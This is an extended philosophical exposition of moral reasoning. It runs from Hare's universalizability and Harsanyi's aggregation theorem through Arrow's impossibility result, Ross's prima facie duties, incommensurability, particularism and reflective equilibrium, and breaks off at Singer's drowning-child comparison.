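R. M. Hare hoped to give argument a larger role in ethics than the emotivists had given it, and he began with the word "ought". He thought that moral judgements are *universalizable*, so anyone who judges that one person ought to do something must judge the same of everyone in a relevantly similar situation. He also thought that they are *prescriptive*, so anyone who sincerely accepts such a judgement is telling people, himself included, to act on it.

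In Hare's best-known example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B is tempted to have A locked up. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, sets out the argument against him:

1. B considers the judgement "I ought to put A in prison, because he will not pay me."
2. If he accepts it, he must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who does not pay.
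3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to imprison him.
4. Since "ought" is prescriptive, B must then be willing to say "Let C put me in prison."
5. He is not willing to say this, so he has to give up the judgement he started with.

The argument does not rely on B's fear of what C will do, because even if B owed nobody anything, Hare would ask him to imagine an identical case in which he was the debtor. Hare was careful to ask what B says *now* about that case. If Hare asked what B *would* say as a debtor, B could reply that he would no doubt object, but that his opinion in an imaginary situation has no bearing on his opinion today.

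Don Locke complained that universalizability is trivial, because it requires only that people judge cases alike unless the cases differ, and any two cases differ somehow. Hare himself said that no substantive moral principle follows from universalizability alone. The second feature makes the requirement harder to satisfy. If B claims that A deserves prison because A has red hair, B must be ready to go to prison himself in a case where he has red hair and owes the money, which few people can sincerely accept.

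Alasdair MacIntyre objected that Hare had mistaken one kind of morality, the liberal kind that judges everyone by the same standard, for the logic of all moral language. A pacifist may think he ought to refuse to fight, yet decline on moral grounds to say that others ought to refuse too. MacIntyre also cited Captain Oates, who walked out into the Antarctic snow to give his companions a better chance of survival. Someone who felt he had to do the same might not think everyone in his place ought to. These are real moral judgements, but they do not help B, who wants to do something to another person that he would not accept being done to him.

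B can avoid the argument more simply by dropping the word "ought" and saying only that he is going to put A in prison. Hare accepted that his argument cannot force anyone to make moral judgements.

### Interests, ideals and the fanatic

Hare distinguished conflicts between interests from conflicts between ideals. The cellist wants another hour of practice and the driver wants another hour of sleep. If each imagines having the other's wants as well as the other's place, they can both ask which arrangement they could accept from both sides. A person with an ideal may refuse to treat it as one want among others. If B believes that debtors deserve to suffer, whoever they are, he can sincerely say "Let C put me in prison." Hare called such a person a *fanatic*, and his main example was a Nazi who sincerely holds that he too should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish.

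In 1963 Hare thought that his argument could not refute the fanatic, although he expected real fanatics to be rare once people vividly imagined being the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he later tried to answer the fanatic by treating an ideal as a preference about how everyone should live, whose weight depends only on how many people hold it and how strongly. Anyone who prescribes for all situations, including those in which he is in someone else's place, has to give equal weight to equally strong preferences. A fanatic who puts his ideal above other people's more intense desires is then a kind of egoist. The result is a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences as fully as possible.

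This answer works against a lone Nazi, but if enough people hold a cruel ideal strongly enough, their preferences could outweigh those of a few victims. Hare could exclude preferences about other people's lives, such as a tenant's wish that no foreigner should live in the building, and count only what affects each person's own life. He sometimes wrote as if only interests in this narrower sense mattered. But the meaning of "ought" does not seem to determine which preferences to exclude.

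The step from imagining a preference to sharing it is also doubtful. Hare held that if I think of myself as Napoleon at Waterloo, I must to some extent prescribe that Napoleon should win in that imagined case. Yet people can imagine Napoleon's longing for victory in detail and still want him to lose, even for the case in which they are him.

Someone can accept all of Hare's premises and still ask why they should *add up* everyone's preferences. They might consider everyone's position with equal care and then favour whoever is worst off. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Hare took the summing for granted, as Mill and Sidgwick had.

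### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for summing in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people, a set of possible outcomes, and all the lotteries that assign probabilities to those outcomes. It has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences among the lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, so a utility function *u*ᵢ represents them.
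2. The preferences of an impartial judge among the same lotteries also satisfy those axioms, so a utility function *W* represents them.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the judge does too. If, in addition, someone finds it better, the judge finds it better. This is a *Pareto condition*.

It follows that there are positive numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *c* such that

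*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*.

The judge must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that the possible weights depend on how strong the Pareto condition is. If the judge only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, some weights may be zero or even negative, and a negative weight means that the judge counts that person's gain as a loss.

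The first two conditions rest on four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries (*completeness*). If she finds one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third (*transitivity*). Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others does not change which of them she prefers (*independence*). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else (*continuity*).

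Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people sharing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, *s*, is defined the same way. On the judge's scale, two coconuts count as 0 and two bananas as 1. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has some value *w* between these, and the reverse has a value *v*. The aim is to find the value *x* that the judge must give to an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob.

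1. Imagine a coin toss in which heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. The judge values it at *x*/2.
2. In a second toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
3. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither prefers one toss to the other, so by the Pareto condition the judge must value them equally.
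4. When Bob gets a coconut anyway, Ann finds an apple exactly as good as her gamble on a banana. The judge must agree, and so values an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob at *aw*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth *sv*.
5. The second toss is therefore worth (*aw* + *sv*)/2. Since this equals *x*/2, *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

If *a* is 0.6, *s* is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5, the judge must value the combination of apple and strawberry at 0.7. The premises don't include a rule for adding one person's good to another's. Expected-utility theory requires people to add up the values of possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the Pareto condition extends this adding from possible outcomes to people. The proof also assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob, which Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992.

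The theorem does not determine the sizes of the weights. A judge who weights Ann at 0.9 and Bob at 0.1 satisfies all three conditions. To rule this out, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping Ann's and Bob's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This principle makes sense only if we can compare one person's well-being with another's.

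### The impartial observer and Rawls's veil

Harsanyi had published a second argument in 1953, which he later developed. He imagined an observer who has to choose between social arrangements, knowing that she has an equal chance of becoming each person affected. When she imagines being the driver, she takes on his tastes as well as his circumstances, so she ranks his prospects as he does. If her own preferences satisfy expected-utility theory, she will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, which for a fixed group is also the one with the highest total. Harsanyi thought moral judgements are the preferences of such an observer.

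Suppose the observer measures both neighbours' utilities on a single scale. If the cellist plays until eleven, her utility is 0.9 and the driver's is 0.3. If she stops at half past nine, hers is 0.5 and his is 0.6. The late schedule averages 0.6 and the early one 0.55, so the observer lets the cellist play until eleven.

John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his *original position*, people choose principles for the basic institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or aims in life. They also cannot estimate their chances of occupying any particular position in that society. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then allow inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off group. This limit on inequalities resembles *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result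 is best. Maximin would favour the early schedule for the neighbours, because its lowest figure is 0.5 rather than 0.3. But Rawls measured people's shares by goods such as income and opportunity rather than utility, and he did not intend his principles for disputes about noise.

Harsanyi thought maximin an irrational way to choose. He described someone with a dull job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago, but must fly there to take it. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires him to turn down the job, however small the risk. Rawls agreed that this would be foolish. He defended maximin only for a choice in which the parties have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about what they might gain above a decent minimum, and some alternatives could leave them with lives they could not bear. These conditions make caution reasonable, but they hardly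 justify refusing every gain to everyone else for the sake of a tiny gain to the worst off.

Rawls had another objection that does not depend on maximin. When one person accepts pain today for pleasure next year, she gets the pleasure herself. When the driver loses sleep so that the cellist can practise, nobody compensates him. Harsanyi's observer treats their two lives as possible futures of her own, so she treats his loss as if it were the result of a gamble she had chosen to take. Sidgwick had thought the distinction between persons important enough to make egoism reasonable, and Rawls thought it made simply adding up people's gains and losses unfair. Harsanyi can fairly reply that an equal chance of being each person is just a way of giving their interests equal weight. But then the equal chances express a moral view about how to weigh people's interests and cannot be independent evidence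 for it.

### Whether utility measures well-being

Harsanyi's utilities, like those in bargaining theory, come from choices between gambles, but utilitarians want to add up well-being. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, objected that the theorems don't show that the two are the same. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, and a judge must choose between two outcomes for two people.

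| Well-being of the two people | Sum of well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The equal outcome has the greater sum of utilities, but the unequal one has the greater sum of well-being. A judge who follows Harsanyi's theorem here is a *prioritarian* rather than a utilitarian in the traditional sense, because she counts a gain in well-being for more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

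People with such utilities are cautious about risk. Either person would prefer a certain well-being of 4, which has a utility of 2, to a coin toss for 9 or 0, which has an expected utility of 1.5. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that the theorem matters even if Sen is right, because it links the correct attitude to inequality with the correct attitude to risk. To get from the theorem to traditional utilitarianism, one would have to show that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being. They should then be indifferent between keeping what they have and tossing a coin to double it or lose it all, which few people find plausible at first sight.

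Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* and questions what the numbers 9 and 4 mean. She imagines people moving cubic packages through doorways. They can easily agree which of two packages is bigger, but they can't say whether a package "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide until they decide whether that means twice the side, face area or volume. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similarly unsettled when the early utilitarians used it. People agreed fairly well about which lives went better, but nothing fixed how *much* better. Harsanyi was therefore free to define the word precisely by the scale that gambles provide, and on that scale the utilitarian formula follows from his premises. She concedes that the formula includes weights, which need not be equal.

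Sen believed that people could judge differences in well-being by introspection, without considering gambles. Another way to construct a scale is to count years of life in good health and treat each year as equally valuable. The choice in the table is then whether two patients should each live four more years, or one should live nine more and the other none. That question has a clear meaning without any mention of gambles, and reasonable people disagree about it. Greaves can reply that counting years is only one of several possible scales, and that it assumes a ninth year adds as much to a life as a first. She is probably right that the meaning of "well-being" doesn't determine which scale to use. But if Harsanyi's scale already reflects people's caution, a prioritarian can often accept his formula without changing her mind about any case, so utilitarianism's victory is partly a matter of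 vocabulary.

The table also causes trouble for a judge who adds up well-being. Suppose she must choose between giving two people 4 each for certain and tossing a coin to decide which of them gets 9 and which gets 0. Both people prefer the certain outcome, but she prefers the toss because the total is 9 however the coin lands, rather than 8. She violates the Pareto condition unless she measures well-being by the same scale that governs people's choices under risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) prove a general result of this kind in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. If a traditional utilitarian with her own measure of well-being can extend her judgements to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, then, given some technical assumptions, her measure must agree with the utilities from gambles, apart from the choice of zero and unit. This shows what a utilitarian has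 to believe if she wants to respect unanimous preferences about risk, but it gives nobody else a reason to become a utilitarian.

### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection to Harsanyi's theory that applies even if utility and well-being are the same. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally and would benefit equally. It can give the kidney to the first patient or toss a coin. If a transplant counts as 1 and going without as 0, the total is 1 whoever gets the kidney, so both options have an expected value of 1. The theory therefore requires the judge to be indifferent between them. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

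Diamond's judgement conflicts with the independence axiom. If it is equally good for either patient to have the kidney, the axiom implies that tossing a coin between them is just as good as giving it to the first outright. Diamond accepted the axiom for a person choosing for herself but rejected it for society.

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper whose title asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", meaning the rationality of expected-utility theory. He argued that people who decide on behalf of others should, if anything, meet a higher standard of rationality than those who decide only for themselves. A defender of Harsanyi can add that coin tosses are useful because they prevent bribery and spare doctors from having to choose. But many people would think the second patient had a complaint if the hospital never gave her a chance, even if the doctors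 were honest and nobody would ever learn how they decided.

Diamond's view seems to imply that the hospital should go on tossing the coin for ever. Once the coin has landed in favour of the first patient, the hospital must again choose between giving him the kidney and tossing a coin, and if a toss is always better, it should toss again. Mark Machina, another economist, answered a similar challenge with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she can sensibly reply that he has already had his chance.

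Her reply suggests a way to keep the axiom. John Broome argued that unfair treatment is itself a harm to the person who suffers it. For the second patient, losing a fair toss and never having had a chance are then different outcomes, and the judge may value them differently without breaking any axiom. This is a good solution, but it makes the theorem less independent of moral argument. Before applying the axioms, someone has to decide whether being denied a fair chance makes an outcome worse, which can't be derived from the axioms.

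### Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi's judge needs to know how much people gain or lose, and many economists have doubted that anyone can compare such gains between people. The obvious alternative is to use only each person's ranking of the options, as in a vote. Suppose three tenants have to agree on a use for the basement. One is a cellist who would like a practice room, another is a driver who wants somewhere to keep the bicycle he rides to work, and the third is a mother of twins who needs a laundry.

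| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellist | practice room | laundry | bicycle store |
| Driver | bicycle store | practice room | laundry |
| Mother | laundry | bicycle store | practice room |

The cellist and the driver prefer the practice room to the laundry, so it wins by two votes to one. The laundry beats the bicycle store by two to one, and the bicycle store beats the practice room by two to one. Each tenant has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option they choose, two of the three would have preferred another.

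In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No rule for turning the rankings of a finite group into a single ranking of three or more options can satisfy all five of his conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. The group's ranking must be complete and transitive. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, there must be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

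Arrow's result does not contradict Harsanyi's. Weymark notes that Harsanyi's theorems deal with one fixed set of individual preferences, whereas Arrow wanted a rule for every possible set. Arrow's rules also ignore how strongly people feel and how badly off they are. Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately does not remove the impossibility, as long as nobody may compare one person's measurements with another's. If we allow those comparisons, several rules become possible. Suppose the tenants can agree on how well off each of them would be:

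| | Practice room | Laundry | Bicycle store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellist | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Driver | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Mother | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| **Total** | **16** | **15** | **11** |
| **Lowest** | **1** | **3** | **2** |

These figures fit the same rankings as before, but there is no longer a circle. Adding them up favours the practice room. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest figure is highest, favours the laundry, because the practice room would leave the mother with a well-being of only 1. To add, the tenants must be able to compare one person's gains with another's, whereas to apply maximin they need only know who would be worse off than whom.

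Ng points out in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can explain demand for goods without comparing different people's utility, but cannot settle questions of distribution that way. People also make such comparisons constantly, for example when they give up a seat to someone on crutches. These judgements are often rough, and perhaps no one can tell that the mother gains four points from a laundry where the cellist loses three. But refusing to compare is not neutral, because it leaves the tenants with no ground for saying that the mother's need for a laundry matters more than someone else's mild convenience.

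### Which premises reason supplies

Some of the premises are plausibly requirements of rationality. A person who prefers the laundry to the bicycle store, the bicycle store to the practice room and the practice room to the laundry might pay a little for each exchange and end up where she started, but poorer. This gives an individual a reason to have transitive preferences. Independence is more controversial even for individuals, though many decision theorists defend it. It is also less clear that rationality requires being able to rank every pair of options, since a person who can't rank a life in music against a life near her family may not have made any mistake.

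Applying these axioms to an impartial judge requires further justification, because the three tenants are not one person and logic does not require a group to have a consistent ranking. It is reasonable to expect consistency from someone who claims to judge what is best overall, but Diamond's coin example shows that people can disagree about what consistency requires when fairness is at stake.

The Pareto condition is a moral assumption. Harsanyi called it an "individualism postulate" because it makes the goodness of an outcome depend only on how good it is for individuals. Someone who values an ancient forest for its own sake, or who thinks equality is good even when it benefits nobody, can reject this without contradicting himself. The condition is more contentious when applied to gambles. Greaves mentions the objection that people may have the final word on their own tastes, but not on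 the facts. If two men agree to a duel because each is sure he will win, their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea.

Equal weight is a moral assumption too. An aristocrat who counts each noble's utility ten times and each peasant's once can satisfy every condition of the aggregation theorem. Hare would ask him whether he accepts this weighting for a case in which he is a peasant, and most aristocrats would find it hard to say yes sincerely. But if he does say yes, or declines to talk about what *ought* to happen, he has not made a logical error. Neither theorem determines whose utilities to include, since both take the list of people as given.

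The formal results still constrain people who share the moral premises. A hospital committee may believe that only patients' interests matter, that all patients count equally, and that it should never overrule what every patient prefers. If it also accepts expected-utility theory, it cannot reject adding up patients' utilities merely because doing so seems cold, but has to say which of those beliefs it would give up.

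## Moral conflicts that no general rule seems to settle

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a judge should add up the things that matter, but only if she can measure them all on one scale. People who face a hard moral choice often cannot find such a scale. The standard example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The details of his case affect how much reasoning could have helped him.

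### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) explains that the young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 and that he longed to avenge him. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans, and his mother lived only for her remaining son. He would certainly help her if he stayed. Leaving might allow him to help a whole nation, but he might also wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office.

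Sartre considered what could have guided the student. Christians are taught to love their neighbour, but that does not settle whether he owed more love to his mother or to the fighters. Kant forbids treating people merely as means, and the student risked doing this to his mother if he left and to the fighters if he stayed. The student then proposed to follow his stronger feeling. Sartre objected that the student could learn how much he loved his mother only by staying with her, so he could not use that love to decide whether to stay. Asking for advice would not help either, because someone who picks a priest from the Resistance already knows roughly what the priest will say. Sartre told the student that he was free and had to choose.

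Sartre is convincing about the rules but exaggerates about feelings, since a son can find out how much he loves his mother from his fear when she is ill. Sartre's own description of the case also contains reasons that bear on the choice. If the student learned that Spain was holding every Frenchman who crossed the border, his case for leaving would be weaker.

Sartre denied that such a choice is just a whim. He compared it to painting, where no rule fixes the picture in advance but people can still judge the result. He also thought that anyone who chooses is choosing for all mankind, and ought to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. That view is hard to reconcile with what he told the student, because someone who chooses on behalf of everybody should be able to give a reason others could assess.

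### Ross's duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people can give such reasons without a formula for combining them. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) lists what he calls *prima facie duties*, which are to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return services, distribute happiness according to merit, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid injuring anyone. An act that fulfils one of these would be one's duty if it had no other morally important features. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you could prevent a serious accident. You ought to break the promise, but it still matters, so you should feel some compunction and make it up to your friend.

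Ross was arguing against G. E. Moore's view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. He supposes that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. Ross thinks that one extra unit does not justify breaking the promise. A utilitarian may reply that broken promises also weaken trust, so the real totals are 1,000 + *x* and 1,001 − *y*. Ross answers that we can increase B's benefit until breaking the promise is again very slightly better, and the utilitarian must then say that you should break it. He also imagines two men dying alone together, and thinks a promise between them would still bind even though keeping it could not strengthen public trust. A utilitarian can insist that our respect for promises is a useful habit that misleads us in such odd cases, but must then give up a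 conviction that most people hold firmly.

Ross offers only rough guidance for conflicts between duties. Promises, reparation and gratitude usually come before doing good, and avoiding harm is more binding than helping. Beyond this, he says, there are no general rules, and a person must study the situation until she forms a considered opinion. He thinks the principles are as self-evident as mathematical axioms, but that a verdict on a particular act is only probable, like a judgement about the beauty of a poem.

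Ross answers the complaint that this is not a method by arguing that a utilitarian who values both knowledge and pleasure also has only opinion to go on when deciding which good is greater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ross sometimes writes as if duties had weights and the heavier side won. But calling the duty to prevent the accident "stronger" may only restate the conclusion that you should prevent it, since nobody measures the two duties before reaching that conclusion.

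Mill and Sidgwick thought that rational choice requires more. According to the same entry, Sidgwick assumed that reason can settle a conflict between two principles only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported. This leads to a single supreme principle, which for Mill was the principle of utility. However, to accept a supreme principle, a person must first judge that it is better supported than the convictions it overrules, and she has no higher principle on which to base that judgement. If she can judge reasonably there, it is hard to see why she could not also do so when keeping a promise conflicts with helping at an accident.

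### Options that cannot be ranked

Ross assumed that one duty is normally more pressing than the other, even if nobody can prove which. Other philosophers think that two options can be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The main argument for this is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist:

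1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, would be better than the original one.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So they are not equally good, and neither is better.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or that the two are equal, but that we know too little to tell. John Broome argues that "better" is vague, like "bald", so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one career is better. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but Mozart was certainly more creative than a dreadful sculptor. Chang imagines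 a series of sculptors from Michelangelo to the dreadful one, each slightly worse than the one before. She thinks one such small difference cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics have noticed that this resembles the argument that, because losing one hair never makes someone bald, nobody ever goes bald.

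The disagreement affects what a rational person may do. If a choice is justified only when the option is at least as good as every alternative, nobody can justify choosing either career. Amartya Sen defends a weaker standard, on which people may choose an option as long as no alternative is better. A person may then rationally choose either career. Sen's standard seems more sensible, because someone who waited for proof that one career was at least as good as the other would end up with neither.

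A difficulty with the weaker standard, however, is that it allows her to pay to end up where she began, like someone with circular preferences. Suppose she chooses music, then switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. The standard permits each switch because she cannot rank the two options. Finally, she pays a small fee to return to her original musical career, which is clearly better than the one she now has.

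Broome answers that she may change her mind if she repudiates her earlier choice, and that something is wrong only if she endorses both choices at once. Others point out that a career is worth little unless one sticks to it. Chang adds that people can create new reasons by committing themselves, so once the student has committed himself to caring for his mother, he may have a new reason to stay. Her account captures what is attractive in Sartre's talk of commitment, without implying that a commitment could make a clearly worse option reasonable.

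James Griffin observes that even when we know which option is better, whichever we choose may not replace what we lose by giving up the other. So feeling torn does not prove that options are incommensurable. A better test for the student is to imagine that a friend could shorten his wait in Spain by a week. If he is still just as undecided, his options were not exactly tied. But if his aunt offered to move in with his mother, he might know at once that he should go. Incommensurability leaves him free to choose either option only as long as neither changes very much.

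### Dancy's particularism

Ross believed that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when other things count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* therefore describes him as a generalist about prima facie duties but not about what one ought to do overall. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *particularism*, rejects even Ross's general principles. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* summarises his view that a reason in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count on the opposite side. Suppose you borrow a book and then discover that the lender stole it from a library. Having borrowed it from him would normally be a reason to return it to him, but here it is not. People's pleasure usually counts in favour of an event, but a crowd's pleasure at a public hanging makes the hanging worse.

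The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports that particularists also argue from history. Brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles for centuries, and none of their proposals has won general agreement. This is weak evidence for particularism, because philosophers have not agreed about the hard cases either.

Generalists reply that Dancy has described the reasons incompletely. They say you have a reason to return a book if you borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it, and pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in another person's suffering. Dancy answers that such a list of qualifications may never end. He also distinguishes a reason from the conditions it depends on. Your reason to return the book is that you borrowed it, and the lender's right to lend it is only a condition for that reason to count. But a generalist can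 accept this distinction and write a principle that includes both the reason and its conditions. Dancy therefore needs to show that nobody could complete the list, and his examples do not show this.

Reasons may also differ in how far they depend on context. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a "weak" particularism, according to which some considerations count for an act in some cases and against it in others, while other considerations always count the same way. This is more plausible than Dancy's view. The moral relevance of borrowing clearly depends on the circumstances, but it is hard to imagine a case in which an infant's agony is itself a reason to cause it.

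Even if Dancy were correct about what makes acts right or wrong, principles could still be useful. The driver who wants to hammer on the cellist's door at midnight may not be the best judge of whether tonight is a special case. He might do better by following a principle with a few exceptions than by relying on his own sense of the situation.

### MacIntyre's rival traditions

Dancy and his critics at least agree on what would count as a good argument. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argued that people often disagree even about this, because standards of practical reasoning belong to particular traditions. An Aristotelian, starting from the purposes of human life in a community, would ask Sartre's student what a good son and a good citizen would do. A follower of Hume would start from the passions and ask what the student and those around him care about. MacIntyre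 thought the student would have no neutral standard for judging which of them was reasoning correctly.

MacIntyre denied that this makes all traditions equally good. A tradition may run into problems that it cannot solve by its own standards. If a rival can solve those problems and also explain why the first tradition was bound to fail, people in the first tradition have good reason *by their own standards* to change their minds. This is a believable account of how people can reason their way out of the views they grew up with, but it applies only when a tradition has problems it cannot solve. Two traditions could both succeed by their own standards and still give the student opposite advice, and MacIntyre has no argument for choosing between them.

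The traditions nevertheless have much in common. Aristotelians and Humeans both correct factual mistakes, object when people make exceptions for themselves, and argue from undisputed cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning, observes that judges with different theories can often agree on how to treat a case by comparing it with earlier ones. Philosophers have developed methods that rely mainly on this common ground.

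### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls named the best known of these methods *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman had earlier described how logicians test rules of inference against the inferences people accept, and reject inferences that break rules they are unwilling to change. As Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the moral version, people bring principles and judgements into agreement by revising either. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

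1. Collect your considered judgements, meaning those you make calmly, with the relevant facts, and without a stake in the outcome.
2. Look for principles that would explain them.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise whichever you have less reason to believe after reflection.
4. Compare your principles with rival principles, the arguments for them, and what you know about the world.
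5. Repeat this until everything fits, and start again if a new case or argument disturbs it.

Suppose a woman believes that lying is always wrong, but also thinks that a householder may lie to soldiers who are hunting a refugee in her attic. She is surer about the householder, so she changes the principle to permit lies that spare people great suffering. This would allow a doctor to hide a fatal illness from a patient who has asked for the truth, which seems wrong to her, so she changes the principle again to permit lies only to people who have no right to the information. She then remembers that she has been praising her sister's failing business plan, and that she had always considered this praise kind. Her sister asked for an honest opinion before investing her savings, and has a right to one. This time the woman keeps the principle and gives up her judgement about the praise.

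In this procedure, general principles and judgements about cases can correct each other, and no single belief has to be the foundation for all the others. Rawls can therefore reject Sidgwick's assumption that people need a higher principle to resolve every conflict.

### Whether the method only tidies up prejudice

Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, discuss the objection that a method which starts with bad judgements will end with them, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". A slave-owner in Virginia in 1850 might believe that slavery is permissible, that it is wrong to separate children from their parents, and that enslaved people cannot manage their own lives. By then Frederick Douglass had escaped from slavery, written a celebrated autobiography and founded a newspaper. If the slave-owner takes such evidence seriously, he loses a belief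 that supported his defence of slavery and still has to reconcile slavery with what he thinks about families, so the method gives him good reasons to change his mind.

A defender of slavery who believes that separating families is wrong could make his beliefs consistent by rejecting slavery, but he could also do so by deciding that separating families is acceptable. Reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together, allows the second choice if he is more certain that slavery is acceptable than of anything else. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath make a similar argument about an imaginary person who is convinced that people are occasionally required to kill at random. He might make all his beliefs fit together and still be unreasonable, so some starting points must deserve more confidence than others.

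Rawls tried to filter out unreliable judgements at the start, including those people make hesitantly. In his entry on the method for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Knight suggests that this might make matters worse. A person with far-right views may still feel some attraction to equality and liberty, and these hesitant judgements could be the ones that would correct his views. Discounting judgements that benefit the person making them is more useful. The slave-owner has a large financial interest in believing that slavery is permissible, which gives him a reason to distrust his certainty, though he may not admit it.

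Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so every method has to appeal to human judgement somewhere. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that a formula would avoid relying on judgement, because someone applying Harsanyi's theorem also has to decide whose interests count. But it does not show that our judgements are reliable. Ross compared the convictions of thoughtful people to the observations that scientists start from, and noted that we reject some of both as illusions. We can use a ruler to find out which visual impression was an illusion, but we can check a moral conviction only against the facts and our other moral convictions. Reflective equilibrium can expose a prejudice that rests on false beliefs or conflicts with something its holder cares about more, but it may not change the views of a thoroughly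 consistent bigot.

### The drowning child

People can also test their judgements by comparing two cases without first looking for a principle. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, gave the most famous example in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. If you pass a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. Most people who could save a distant child by giving money think that giving would be generous but that they may keep the money. The comparison then proceeds in steps:

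1. You judge that you must save the child in the pond.
2. You judge that you need not save the child abroad.
3. If both judgements are right, some difference between the cases must explain why.
4. Propose a difference, then imagine a pair of cases that differ only in that respect.
5. If your verdict does not change, look for another difference. If you find none, give up one of the judgements.

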